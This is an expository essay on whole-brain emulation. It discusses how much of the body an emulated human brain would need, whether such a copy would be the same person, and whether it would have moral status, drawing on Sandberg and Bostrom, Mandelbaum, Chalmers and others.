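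Researchers have had to take a different approach with rodents. In 2024, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained an artificial network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats move. The network's wiring was not copied from a rat's brain, but its activity predicted activity in two movement areas of real rats' brains better than the rats' movements did. This suggests that controlling a similar body can produce some similar patterns of activity, even in a network with a very different origin. It also shows that a trained model can be informative if researchers compare its internal activity with an animal's, which is roughly what the stricter version of the embodied Turing test requires.

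### Why lifelike behaviour isn't evidence of experience

When dust collects on Eon's simulated fly, the fly stops walking and cleans its antennae. The dust is an instruction to activate some touch neurons, and the cleaning, which makes the fly look bothered, is a trained movement that starts when certain other neurons fire. The fly also has nothing like hunger to make sugar more welcome at some times than at others. Anyone who thinks feelings depend on regulating a body has no reason to expect this fly to have them.

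A functionalist has little more reason to credit the model with feelings, since so many of the functions are missing. The model's success at predicting which neurons respond to sugar doesn't help much, because nobody knows which neural activity in a fly goes with experience, or whether flies have experiences at all. Lifelike movement isn't good evidence of feeling either. The sphinx's walking would look just as alive to someone who didn't know it had a worm's brain, and they would have no good reason to conclude from it that the sphinx had feelings.

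Better models could settle many questions about the control of movement. For example, researchers could cut off the signals from the legs in both a model and a living fly and see whether the two walk worse in the same way. If they did, that would be good evidence that the model had captured what the legs contribute. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for experience, because nobody can measure what the living fly feels.

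## How much of the body would a copy of a human brain need?

Eon's simulated fly moves around with only a handful of signals passing between its brain and body. Ruth's brain exchanges signals with her body along millions of nerve fibres and also responds to what is in her blood. Engineers emulating her brain would have to decide, for each channel, whether to reproduce the signals exactly, approximate them or leave them out.

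### The channels between brain and body

Twelve pairs of cranial nerves, including the optic and vagus nerves, connect the brain directly to the head and to some internal organs. The spinal cord connects it to most of the rest of the body. The table gives rounded values for a healthy adult.

| Channel | What it carries | Size or concentration | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optic nerves | Signals from the eyes | About a million fibres each | About a twentieth of a second from eye to cortex |
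| Most other cranial nerves | Smell, hearing, balance, taste and feeling in the face; commands to the eyes, face and tongue | About 30,000 fibres in each hearing nerve | Mostly a few hundredths of a second |
| Vagus nerves | The state of the heart, lungs and gut; commands to them | Roughly 100,000 fibres each, most of them leading to the brain | Often only about 1 metre per second |
| Spinal cord | Touch, position, pain and temperature; commands to the muscles | About a million fibres from the cortex on each side, and many more coming up | From 1 to about 100 metres per second |
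| Hormones | Stress, hunger, growth, sex and the balance of salt and water | Cortisol about 100 nanograms per millilitre in the morning; adrenaline thousands of times less at rest | Seconds to hours |
| Immune signals | Infection and injury | Interleukin-6 a few picograms per millilitre, and over a thousand times more in severe infections | Minutes to hours |
| Blood gases | Oxygen and carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide at a pressure of about 40 millimetres of mercury | Seconds |
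| Glucose | Fuel | 4 to 6 millimoles per litre; thinking suffers below about 3 | Minutes |

The nerves are probably easier to replace than the blood. Neighbouring points on the skin or the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that this orderly layout would let engineers plug in artificial senses and limbs. But a hormone in the blood reaches the whole brain at roughly the same time, and its effects depend on which cells can respond to it.

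The modelled neurons in an emulation should behave differently when the modelled glucose is low, even though the emulation doesn't burn glucose. If engineers fix the glucose at a healthy level, Ruth will never again feel faint from skipping lunch. If they leave out immune signals, she will never have the heavy, withdrawn feeling that comes with flu, though she might not mind either change.

### One cup of tea

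Ruth is thirsty because her blood has become slightly too salty. Light from the cup produces activity in her optic nerves, and three other pairs of cranial nerves turn her eyes towards the cup. Her cortex sends commands down the spinal cord, where local circuits help turn them into muscle contractions. Signals about the position of her arm get back to her brain in one or two hundredths of a second, soon enough for her to correct the movement as she reaches for the cup.

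When her fingers touch the cup, she feels the pressure first. Signals of painful heat take up to about a tenth of a second to travel up her arm, and signals of gentle warmth take most of a second. If the cup is hot enough to burn her, circuits in her spinal cord start pulling her hand away before she feels any pain. Otherwise she picks it up, smells the tea, feels the steam on her lip and swallows. Her thirst fades within minutes, before most of the water has entered her blood, because her brain also responds to signals from her mouth, throat and gut. Half an hour later, she feels more alert because caffeine from the tea is blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy.

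Now suppose the emulation has a generic virtual body with average measurements. Its arm is four centimetres longer than Ruth's, so her first reach knocks the cup over. If the engineers copied her brain but not her spinal cord, no reflex pulls her hand back from the spilt tea, and it stays there until she decides to move it. If the virtual gut sends no signals, she stays thirsty after drinking and keeps pouring more tea. If the engineers didn't model caffeine, the tea doesn't wake her up.

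She would notice the long arm at once and could learn to allow for it. The lack of caffeine would change her afternoons, though she might never notice it was missing.

### An exact body or an adequate one?

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished between an adequate body simulation, which gives an emulation enough information of the right kind to function and act, and a convincing one, which feels almost or exactly like the original body. They thought the first emulations would need only an adequate body. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) included an adequate body, virtual or real, in its description of what whole brain emulation would involve. But it isn't simple to work out which features of the body engineers would have to reconstruct, according to a Gizmodo article for which Sandberg was the main adviser.

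An emulation would need some kind of body before long. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a 1966 study by John Zubek and a colleague as evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. They concluded that an emulation might run briefly with little or no body, but that a human one would eventually need a body and contact with others. This is a good argument against leaving an emulation with nothing to sense or do, but not for giving Ruth her own body back, because the volunteers still had their own bodies and lacked only stimulation.

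Zanichelli and colleagues also report an argument for copying the original body. People's skills are tuned to the length, weight and strength of their own limbs, so an emulation with different limbs might lose them. They cite a 1994 experiment in which Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to reach for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm that pushed their hands off course. At first, their hands followed badly curved paths. With practice the paths became almost straight, and when the robot stopped pushing, they curved the opposite way. So the brain learns the mechanics of a particular arm in detail. But it learned these new mechanics within a single experiment, which suggests that Ruth could get used to a longer arm too.

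Adapting to a generic spinal cord would take longer. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that the cord stores some of what people learn about standing and walking, which a scan of the brain alone would miss. They thought the emulated brain might adapt, but that this could take as long as rehabilitation after an injury, and that its body would be practically paralysed for what the emulation experienced as months. They didn't think this threatened the emulation's identity, since people with spinal injuries remain the same people. Engineers who could scan Ruth's brain could also avoid the problem with little extra effort by scanning her spinal cord, which weighs about 2.5 per cent as much as the brain and, by Sandberg and Bostrom's count, has only about 13.5 million neurons.

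Body chemistry is a better reason to copy the body in detail, because practice can correct only the errors that somebody notices. Ruth can see that she has missed the cup, but she can't tell that her cortisol should have risen when she woke up. If her hormones followed somebody else's pattern, she might just find that she was calmer or sadder than she used to be.

The opposing view, which Zanichelli and colleagues take mainly from the brain preservation researcher Andrew McKenzie, is that a person's identity lies in long-term memories and personality traits, which the brain's structure preserves. Moods and surges of hormones are temporary. People can lose limbs, organs, and even their retinas or cochleas, or have them replaced with artificial ones, without losing their memories or becoming somebody else. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through at most about two dozen electrodes,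 whereas a healthy ear uses about 30,000 nerve fibres. Speech often sounds robotic to new users, but after months of practice most adults who once had normal hearing can follow a conversation.

This shows that a brain can manage with a very crude substitute for one sense. It is weaker evidence about replacing everything at once, since someone with a cochlear implant still has the rest of their body. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, describes uploading as the final step in the gradual replacement of the human body by technology, and questions the philosophical assumptions behind it. That step differs from the earlier ones because an emulation also replaces the brain, the organ that adapts to an artificial hip, heart or ear.

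Medicine suggests a compromise between the two views. People whose thyroid gland fails can become slow, forgetful and depressed, and most recover if they take a daily tablet of the missing hormone. The hormone strongly affects what they are like, but it doesn't have to come from the gland or follow the gland's exact daily rhythm. People with type 1 diabetes, by contrast, have to match their insulin doses to what they eat, and a fixed dose can kill them. An emulation might likewise need only a steady level of some chemicals, while others would have to rise and fall with what Ruth was doing. Engineers could find out which by varying one chemical at a time and seeing what changed, starting with animals.

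### Would a copy of the wiring be enough?

Body chemistry is also central to a more general argument against emulation in *Everything and More*, where the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks whether reproducing somebody's connectome would reproduce their mind. He doesn't think embodied cognition is a serious obstacle. He argues that even if its supporters are right, an emulation would only need something like senses and limbs and some objects to interact with, and anyone who could copy a whole brain could surely supply those.

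He thinks the brain's chemistry is a more serious problem. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the other substances that adjust how neurons behave. These can make a neuron that fires steadily start firing in bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and connection. Drugs can put people to sleep, calm them down or make them hallucinate, probably without changing their connectome. Hormones from the adrenal and sex glands affect aggression and much else.

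Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation must choose between two positions. They can accept what he calls the biological theory, which says that consciousness depends on the particular machinery of our brains, in which case a computer model won't be conscious. Or they can say that the functions that matter happen at a finer level than whole neurons. Then a conscious emulation is still possible, but engineers need vastly more information to build one, and emulation loses its supposed advantage as a relatively simple way to create intelligent machines.

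He adds that an emulation without feelings might not do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and without wants, nothing would move the emulation to act. On many theories it couldn't have beliefs either, since beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to produce action. Its owners would have a "giant calculator" that they didn't know how to control. This part of his argument is more speculative. If a faithful emulation reproduced the brain activity that makes Ruth reach for her tea, it would send the command to reach whether or not it felt thirsty.

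The chemical argument is convincing against anyone who expects a wiring diagram to be enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom didn't expect that. They wrote that a model would probably have to include all the interactions between neurons and the substances that adjust them. Researchers had by then identified more than 200 of these substances. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a real-time model of the human brain as a network of spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Adding the electrical details of each part of each neuron would raise this to 10²², and adding chemical concentrations as well would raise it to 10²⁵, ten million times the first figure. So Mandelbaum is right that the chemistry could make emulation much harder, even if it doesn't make it impossible.

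His argument also implies that the body matters more than he suggests. If cortisol and testosterone affect what Ruth is like, an emulation needs something to do the work of the glands that release them. Mandelbaum asks whether a copy could be you if it were sluggish and sickly while you were full of energy. Two emulations built from the same perfect scan could differ in this way if one had a well-regulated body and the other didn't.

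### How big an obstacle is the body?

The body is still a small part of the problem, because nobody is close to mapping a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses by September 2025 was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Surgeons had removed it from the temporal cortex of a patient with epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, and software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in them. Correcting the software's mistakes by hand took over three and a half hours per neuron, and the first data release included only 104 corrected cells.

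At that rate, correcting all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take around 150 million years of full-time work. Software is improving quickly, and an AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly made correction 84 times faster on high-quality images. If that speedup held for human tissue, nearly two million years of work would remain. Many people might share that work, but better software is more likely to do it.

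Imaging is also slow. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The uncompressed images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025, though recent methods can compress such images by a factor of up to 128.

Even a complete map wouldn't show how each neuron behaves. In people undergoing brain surgery, researchers have recorded about 100 neurons at once with a single probe. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a human brain, so engineers will have to infer what the cells do from their structure and chemistry. They will first need to learn to do this in small animals, where they can check their answers.

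Computing power is less of a problem. A team led by Wenlian Lu ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But the team estimated the connections from brain scans rather than tracing them, and the model had fewer than 48 trillion synapses, whereas the human cortex alone has about 164 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a more detailed model, with five compartments per neuron, would need a cluster about as powerful as xAI's existing Colossus. They warn that moving data between processors could slow the model down a lot. Their estimate also leaves out neuromodulation and the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories, so an emulation like this would soon forget each conversation.

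Simulating a body would add very little to these computing demands. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that modelling a body's muscles in fine detail would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and that simulating realistic surroundings for all the senses would take several times more. Together, these come to less than a thousandth of their estimate for the simplest spiking model of the brain. A less detailed body, with 200 bones and over 300 possible joint movements, was running on an ordinary workstation by 2004.

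These figures cover mechanics and senses rather than organs. A handful of equations might be enough to track the main hormones, gases and nutrients in the blood, and would take very little computing power. But if Stapleton is right that the fine details of organs matter, or if engineers want to model the whole organism down to its more than 30 trillion cells, simulating the body becomes a larger job than simulating the brain. So the body is a minor obstacle only if approximations of its organs are good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing a simulated animal body by connecting a real animal's nervous system to it and seeing whether the animal is fooled.

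### Would the copy be Ruth?

Suppose engineers overcome all these obstacles. Ruth dies, and they slice and scan her preserved brain, since the methods that can trace every synapse destroy the tissue. They run an emulation of it in a virtual body that is taller than hers, with a stranger's face and average hormone levels. The emulation wakes up remembering her life and asks for a cup of tea.

Many philosophers, following John Locke, think that a person continues to exist as long as their psychology does, through overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. On this view the copy is probably Ruth, and the new body matters only if it changes her psychology. If average hormone levels in the new body made a restless woman placid, some of that continuity would be lost. But illness and age can change people at least as much, and we usually still consider them the same people.

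Duplication is a bigger difficulty. Mind Matters (2025) describes a man called Smith who has his mind uploaded twice. The original Smith is still in his ageing body, disappointed, while both copies wake up in new bodies, as he had hoped to. Neither copy has a better claim than the other to be Smith, and they can't both be him, because they are two people and he is one. Some supporters of psychological continuity therefore add that it preserves identity only if a single person is continuous with the original. Oddly, whether the copy is Ruth could then depend on whether somebody in another building has started a second one. Derek Parfit argued instead, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that we should care about psychological continuity itself, and that it hardly matters whether the result counts as the same person.

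In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan defends what he calls the embodied mind account. It holds that a person survives as long as enough of the same brain does, in good enough condition to be capable of consciousness. The part of the body that matters is the brain, so despite its name, the account has little to do with embodied cognition. By this account, the copy isn't Ruth, however much it remembers, because none of her brain is left. If surgeons had instead moved her living brain into a robot, she would have survived, even if the robot looked nothing like her.

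Eric Olson defends animalism in *The Human Animal* (1997). He thinks each of us is a human animal and continues to exist for as long as that animal stays alive. On this view, Ruth was once an embryo with no mind, and she could survive in a permanent coma. The copy isn't that animal, so it isn't Ruth. Even a perfect model of her whole organism wouldn't be Ruth, because if it were alive at all, it would be a new living thing rather than the one that died.

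McMahan and Olson disagree about transplants, though. If surgeons put Ruth's cerebrum, the part of the brain most involved in thinking, into another human body, McMahan holds that she would go with it, while Olson holds that she would stay behind, alive but mindless, as long as her brainstem kept her breathing. Most people find McMahan's answer more natural. Olson replies that there is clearly an animal sitting in Ruth's chair and it seems to be thinking, so if Ruth isn't the animal, there must be two thinkers in the chair. McMahan in turn mentions conjoined twins with two heads who share most of one body, and who are clearly two people but arguably only one animal.

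A more accurate virtual body would therefore make the copy more like Ruth, but only the psychological view implies that it would affect whether the copy *is* Ruth. McMahan and Olson would both deny that the copy is Ruth even if its body matched hers exactly. McMahan's answer would be less clear if engineers had replaced Ruth's neurons with chips one at a time, as in Chalmers's thought experiment, because brains already survive the gradual replacement of most of their molecules.

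### Can anyone count patterns?

Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, objects to uploading on the grounds that a mind reduced to a formal pattern would no longer be an individual that people could count. This objection doesn't depend on any of the accounts above.

There is only one *Middlemarch*, though there are millions of copies, and it makes no sense to ask which copy the novel has moved into. Minds aren't like this, because if Ruth had a twin who was exactly like her in every mental respect, there would still be two minds, and one could have a headache cured while the other went on suffering. So if Ruth's mind were only a pattern, nothing in the pattern could make it hers rather than her twin's. Cappuccio takes supporters of embodied cognition to hold that which mind somebody has depends on the details of what it is physically made of,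 so this problem doesn't arise for them.

The best reply is that nobody needs to identify a mind with a pattern. A file containing Ruth's scan doesn't think, just as a score doesn't make sound. If anything thinks, it is a computer running the file, and each run happens at a particular time and place, so runs can be counted like performances. In a note to *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum draws a similar distinction between a connectome, which is a representation, and an instance of it. In another note, he asks whether uploading his connectome would upload him or only another example of his type. Two computers running Ruth's file would contain two minds with the same pattern, and if one computer broke down, only its mind would stop.

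This shows that there could be individual minds in computers, but it doesn't show that Ruth's mind could move into one. If a mind is a particular run of a pattern, the run in her skull ended when she died, and the one in the computer began later. A believer in uploading needs a further claim, for example that two runs belong to the same mind if the final state of one leads, through the scan, to the first state of the other. That is a version of psychological continuity, and it has the same problem with duplicates. So Cappuccio's argument is effective against the idea that Ruth survives simply because her pattern does, but not against every reason for thinking that she might.

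Counting runs isn't always straightforward either. Some spacecraft carry several computers that perform the same calculations and use the majority result, in case one makes an error. If three computers ran Ruth's emulation in this way, it is hard to say whether there would be one mind or three. Giving each computer its own body would make the question easier. Once one was reaching for a cup while another was looking out of a window, they would have different experiences and soon different memories, so they would be easy to tell apart.

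## Would a copied brain have moral status, and does its body matter?

Even if the copy isn't Ruth, it might be somebody, and people could then wrong it by treating it badly. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A rock has none, so crushing it doesn't wrong the rock, though it might wrong its owner. Most people think dogs have some moral status and humans have more. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. The main candidates are the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, consciousness of any kind, the ability to pursue goals, and being a person. A brain model with no body might have some of these and lack others.

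### Pleasure and pain

In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer. Sentientists agree, holding that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad.

It isn't obvious that something without a body could have such experiences. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, notes that joy and anger have an important bodily component. So either a bodiless machine can't have these states, or we need a broader idea of what they are. The problem is less serious for an emulation of Ruth than for a language model, because the emulation would include the parts of her brain that deal with pleasure and pain. People whose bodies react less to events, or who feel those reactions less, still have emotions. If a bodiless copy of Ruth had experiences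 at all, some would probably feel good or bad, though perhaps less strongly than hers did.

McClelland thinks we can study whether a machine's states are the right kind to feel good or bad without first finding out whether the machine is conscious. Sharks lack the cells that would let them tell colours apart, so we know they don't experience colour, whether or not they experience anything. Similarly, if a machine has no states that would feel good or bad if conscious, it isn't sentient. This is hard to check in a language model, because it may have learned to talk about pain from people who feel it. It is much easier to check in an accurate emulation. If the emulation reproduces the steps by which Ruth's brain produces pain, it has a state that would hurt if conscious, and the only remaining question is whether the emulation is conscious.

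### Chalmers's Vulcans

Suppose losing her body did remove all the emulation's good and bad feelings, but left it conscious. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls a being like this a philosophical Vulcan, after the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*. A philosophical Vulcan consciously perceives, thinks and acts, but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or sadness. It can still have goals, such as advancing science, because it judges them important.

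Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. If he is right, sentience isn't necessary for moral status, or even for the full moral status that humans have.

Chalmers supports these intuitions with an argument. He considers people whose experiences are only very slightly pleasant or unpleasant. If they matter as much as everyone else, a tiny difference in feeling separates them from Vulcans, who supposedly don't matter at all. If they matter much less, real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than people with a wide one, which Chalmers finds just as monstrous. A sentientist's best reply is probably to accept the sharp line between Vulcans and people with faint feelings, and argue that having a capacity at all is different from having more of it.

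Another objection is that Vulcans couldn't really want anything, because on some theories wanting something involves feeling pleasure when you get it. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking, and that people do many dull things without expecting to enjoy them. The philosopher Declan Smithies compares Vulcans to an imaginary man who always turns on radios, but not to hear music or news. The man seems to have no good reason to do it, and Smithies thinks a being without feelings never has a good reason to do anything. But the comparison isn't very close, because Vulcans think their goals matter, while the man doesn't care about radios.

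Smithies has a better counterexample to the view that every conscious being has moral status. He imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and never experiences anything else. It is conscious, but it is hard to see how anyone could make its life better or worse. Chalmers isn't sure what to say about the blob, but he tentatively suggests that any kind of consciousness gives a being some moral status, and that conscious thought gives it full moral status. On that view, a bodiless emulation that could think about its situation would matter as much as Ruth did, whatever it felt.

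*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status*, a 2020 blog post, distinguishes whether Vulcans matter from whether anything in their lives is good or bad for them. Perhaps nothing is, but the post argues that this lack might itself be bad for them, and that we would have strong moral reasons to give them feelings if we could. If an emulation had lost its feelings because it had no body, its makers would have a similar reason to give it a body.

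### Goals without consciousness

Killing a Vulcan may seem wrong partly because it has plans it would never finish. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report led by Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, suggests that beings who consciously pursue their own goals might matter for their own sakes even if they can't feel pleasure or pain. But if goals matter in this way, perhaps they matter without consciousness too. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, thinks cases like these support the view that consciousness isn't necessary for moral status.

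To test this, Chalmers imagines zombies, beings that are as much like us as possible but have no experiences. He would save one conscious human rather than five zombies. He is much less sure whether to save one conscious chicken or a planet of zombies, but says that in practice he would sacrifice the chicken.

Agency doesn't seem to require a body, at least for a mind that already has goals. A bodiless copy of Ruth couldn't reach for her tea, but it could decide what to think about, work through a problem, or plan what to say if it were ever able to speak. Locked-in people have plans and preferences even when they can't carry them out. Chalmers thinks that killing a pure thinker, which has never sensed anything, would be about as bad as killing an ordinary human. An enactivist would object that something with no life to maintain can't have real goals. That might be a good reason not to call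 a thermostat an agent, but it is harder to believe about something that wants to finish a proof.

Personhood requires more than agency. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, use "sapience" for abilities such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. They describe a common view that many animals have some moral status because they are sentient, and that humans have a higher status because they are also sapient. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that "moral powers" can give a being moral status on grounds other than sentience. The phrase is best known from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it for the capacities to have a sense of justice and to pursue an idea of a good life.

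An emulation that reasoned as Ruth does would have these capacities with or without a body, though it would have little chance to be just or unjust if it had nobody to talk to. So someone could answer yes to Daniel Lim's question of whether simulated brains might be persons without settling whether they feel anything. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that philosophers have paid little attention to the moral status of persons who aren't sentient, because we normally assume that every person is sentient.

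### Does the material matter?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, under which two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experiences, and differ only in what they are made of. They argue that rejecting this would be like racism, because silicon and carbon matter no more in themselves than skin colour does. They add a similar principle about origins, so being made by engineers would not lower a brain emulation's moral status.

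This may look like an argument against biological naturalists such as Seth, who thinks consciousness probably depends on life. But a biological naturalist can accept the principle and reason as follows:

1. If an emulation functioned as Ruth does and had the same experiences, it would have the same moral status.
2. Only living things have experiences.
3. The emulation isn't alive.
4. So it doesn't have Ruth's experiences, and the principle doesn't give it her moral status.

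Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that their principle doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious. It applies only once we know what two beings experience and can do. Admitting that the emulation is in agony but ignoring it because it runs on chips would violate the principle, whereas thinking that chips can't produce agony may be mistaken but wouldn't violate it.

The same reasoning applies to bodies. If two emulations had the same experiences and abilities, it would be arbitrary to care more about the one with metal legs than the one with virtual legs. A body can still matter morally if it affects whether an emulation has experiences or what they are like.

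### Verdicts on the four cases

The table compares three views about what consciousness requires. On the brainbound view, the right kind of brain activity is enough. On the functional-body view, a conscious being also needs something that responds to it and lets it control its own sensing and acting. On the living-body view, a conscious being has to be alive. The table assumes that the emulation is accurate and that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient. The brainbound column also assumes that a computer can carry out the relevant brain activity, which some people who hold that view would deny.

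| Case | Brainbound view | Functional-body view | Living-body view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No body | The same moral status as Ruth, and possibly a terrible life | Probably none | None |
| Virtual body | The same as Ruth | The same as Ruth, if acting in a virtual world is enough | None |
| Robot | The same as Ruth | The same as Ruth | None, unless the whole machine maintains itself as living things do |
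| Whole organism | The same as Ruth | The same as Ruth, if acting in a virtual world is enough | None, if a model of a living thing isn't alive |

Ruth keeps her moral status under a general anaesthetic because she can become conscious again. A bodiless emulation might have moral status too, if it would wake up as soon as engineers connected a virtual body. This is more plausible if the emulation had already been living in a virtual body when somebody disconnected it. Without some limit like this, every stored brain scan would have moral status.

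Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues treat having a body as evidence of consciousness rather than a requirement. They list the features a conscious system needs under several scientific theories of consciousness, then check how many an AI system has. They also include agency and embodiment, which people often argue are important for consciousness, according to their 2023 summary in Daily Nous, *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*. A newer version of their work, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, appeared in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in 2025.

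Butlin, Long and colleagues define embodiment fairly undemandingly. In their 2023 report, a system counts as embodied if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model to perceive or to control what it does. A virtual body could therefore be enough. An emulation of Ruth with no body would still have such a model from her life but no way to use it, so it would meet the criterion only partially at most. The approach can't help decide between the functional-body and living-body views, though, because Butlin, Long and colleagues chose theories compatible with computational functionalism.

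### Could having no body be a harm?

On the functional-body view, the bodiless emulation is the least likely of the four to be conscious. But if the brainbound view is true, it could easily be the worst off. It might wake up remembering Ruth's life, try to open its eyes and find that nothing happened. It couldn't hear, feel itself breathe or call for help. By contrast, most locked-in people can hear their families and feel someone holding their hand, and even the volunteers in sensory deprivation studies could feel their own bodies.

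Doctors have already mistaken a conscious person for an unconscious one. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Staff assumed she wasn't aware, so they didn't explain her feeding tube, and she wondered why she didn't eat. After she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she wrote that suction through her mouth had been frightening and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. Researchers who judged a bodiless emulation by its behaviour would be even less likely to notice its suffering.

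However, the emulation might not suffer much. With no racing heart or adrenaline, it might feel less panic than a person would. It might also drift into something like a dream, with an imaginary body and imaginary company. Nobody knows which of these outcomes is most likely, but the worst are bad enough to matter even if a peaceful dream is more probable.

*Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, a blog post, predicts that brain emulations would almost certainly go insane. It argues that human minds are already poorly suited to modern life, and that for every feature of our ancestors' surroundings that engineers remembered to simulate, they would miss perhaps thousands. This argument would also apply to emulations with virtual bodies. But the prediction is far too confident, since many of the missing features might not matter, and engineers could correct some of the others once they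 noticed a problem. The worry is more serious if they supply no body or surroundings at all.

The speed of the computer could make things worse. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain, so that one second of ordinary time seems like about 17 minutes. They suggest, without arguing for it, that if the length of an experience matters morally, we should measure it by how long it seems to whoever is having it. If engineers left a bodiless emulation running at this speed over a weekend, it could experience more than five years alone.

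A virtual body would remove most of the deprivation but would leave the emulation at other people's mercy. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's observation that emulations' bodies "are not self-contained". Anyone with access to the computer could erase an emulation, alter its mind or copy it without its knowledge. Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which you are vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, you can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. Small children are vulnerable in this way until they grow up, but an emulation might have an adult's mind and stay as dependent as a baby for as long as it ran.

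Chomanski doesn't think this always makes it wrong to create emulations. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, on the condition that a man called Balthasar gets a device that can change the child's personality or kill it. It would be fine to accept if everyone in Balthasar's world always acted justly, but not if they were all cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski concludes that whether it's wrong to create emulations depends on whether institutions can stop the powerful from exploiting them. He thinks competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central one, because an emulation that can get what it needs from several independent providers is less vulnerable to each of them.

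A robot body with its own computer and power supply would also help, because an emulation could then walk away from people who mistreated it. So even if an emulation's moral status doesn't depend on whether its body is virtual or physical, a physical body might keep it safer.

### Choosing without knowing which view is true

Suppose researchers want to run an emulation of Ruth for a day, either with no body or with a rather crude virtual one. They aren't sure which view in the table is true. For illustration only, say they give the brainbound view a probability of 30 per cent, the functional-body view 30 per cent and the living-body view 40 per cent. They also guess that a conscious day with no body would be five times as bad as a conscious day in the crude body, and score the two at −10 and −2. To find the expected harm, they multiply each score by the probability that anybody is there to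 experience it:

No body: 0.3 × (−10) = −3

Virtual body: (0.3 + 0.3) × (−2) = −1.2

Leaving out the body halves the chance that the emulation is conscious, but it more than doubles the expected harm. With these probabilities, leaving out the body is the worse choice whenever a bodiless day would be more than twice as bad as a day in the virtual body. Not running the emulation has an expected value of zero, so the researchers would need a good reason to run either version. If they could make the virtual body comfortable enough that a day in it was pleasant, running the emulation with that body would have a positive expected value.

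The answer depends a lot on the probabilities. If the researchers gave the brainbound view only 5 per cent and the functional-body view 55 per cent, the scores would be −0.5 with no body and −1.2 with the virtual body, so leaving out the body would look better.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts, conducted in February and March 2025, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate of the probability that such systems are possible in principle was 90 per cent, the mean was 86.4 per cent, and the most common answer was 100 per cent. Respondents considered brain simulations the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected AI based on machine learning to achieve it first. Their median probability that anyone will ever create a system capable of experience was 73 per cent.

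Caviola and Saad's sample isn't representative of scientists or philosophers, and they warn that it probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They recruited through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and also wrote to people who had published on AI welfare. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. Their backgrounds seem to have affected their answers. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was 50.5 per cent among the specialists on digital minds and 15 per cent among the forecasters, though seven forecasters are too few to tell us much.

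The 90 per cent figure also concerns whether some computer system could be conscious, but the researchers need to know whether a brain model could be conscious without a body. Someone could be sure of the first and still doubt the second.

Calculations like these can also lead to extreme conclusions. Chalmers thinks that if there were even a 0.1 per cent chance that a zombie mattered as much as a conscious chicken, it would be reasonable to let one chicken die to save a thousand zombies. But computers can easily copy emulations. If somebody made a billion copies, a one-in-a-million chance that they were conscious would count for as much as a thousand definitely conscious people. Some people accept this conclusion, but others take it as a reason not to let very small probabilities decide what we do.

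### How much caution is enough?

A simpler approach is to treat an emulation like whatever it copies, which is roughly what Sandberg (2014) proposed for animals in *Ethics of brain emulations*. According to BioEdge, Sandberg would assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Sandberg also suggested virtual painkillers, which might be easier to perfect than real ones because the experimenter controls the whole model.

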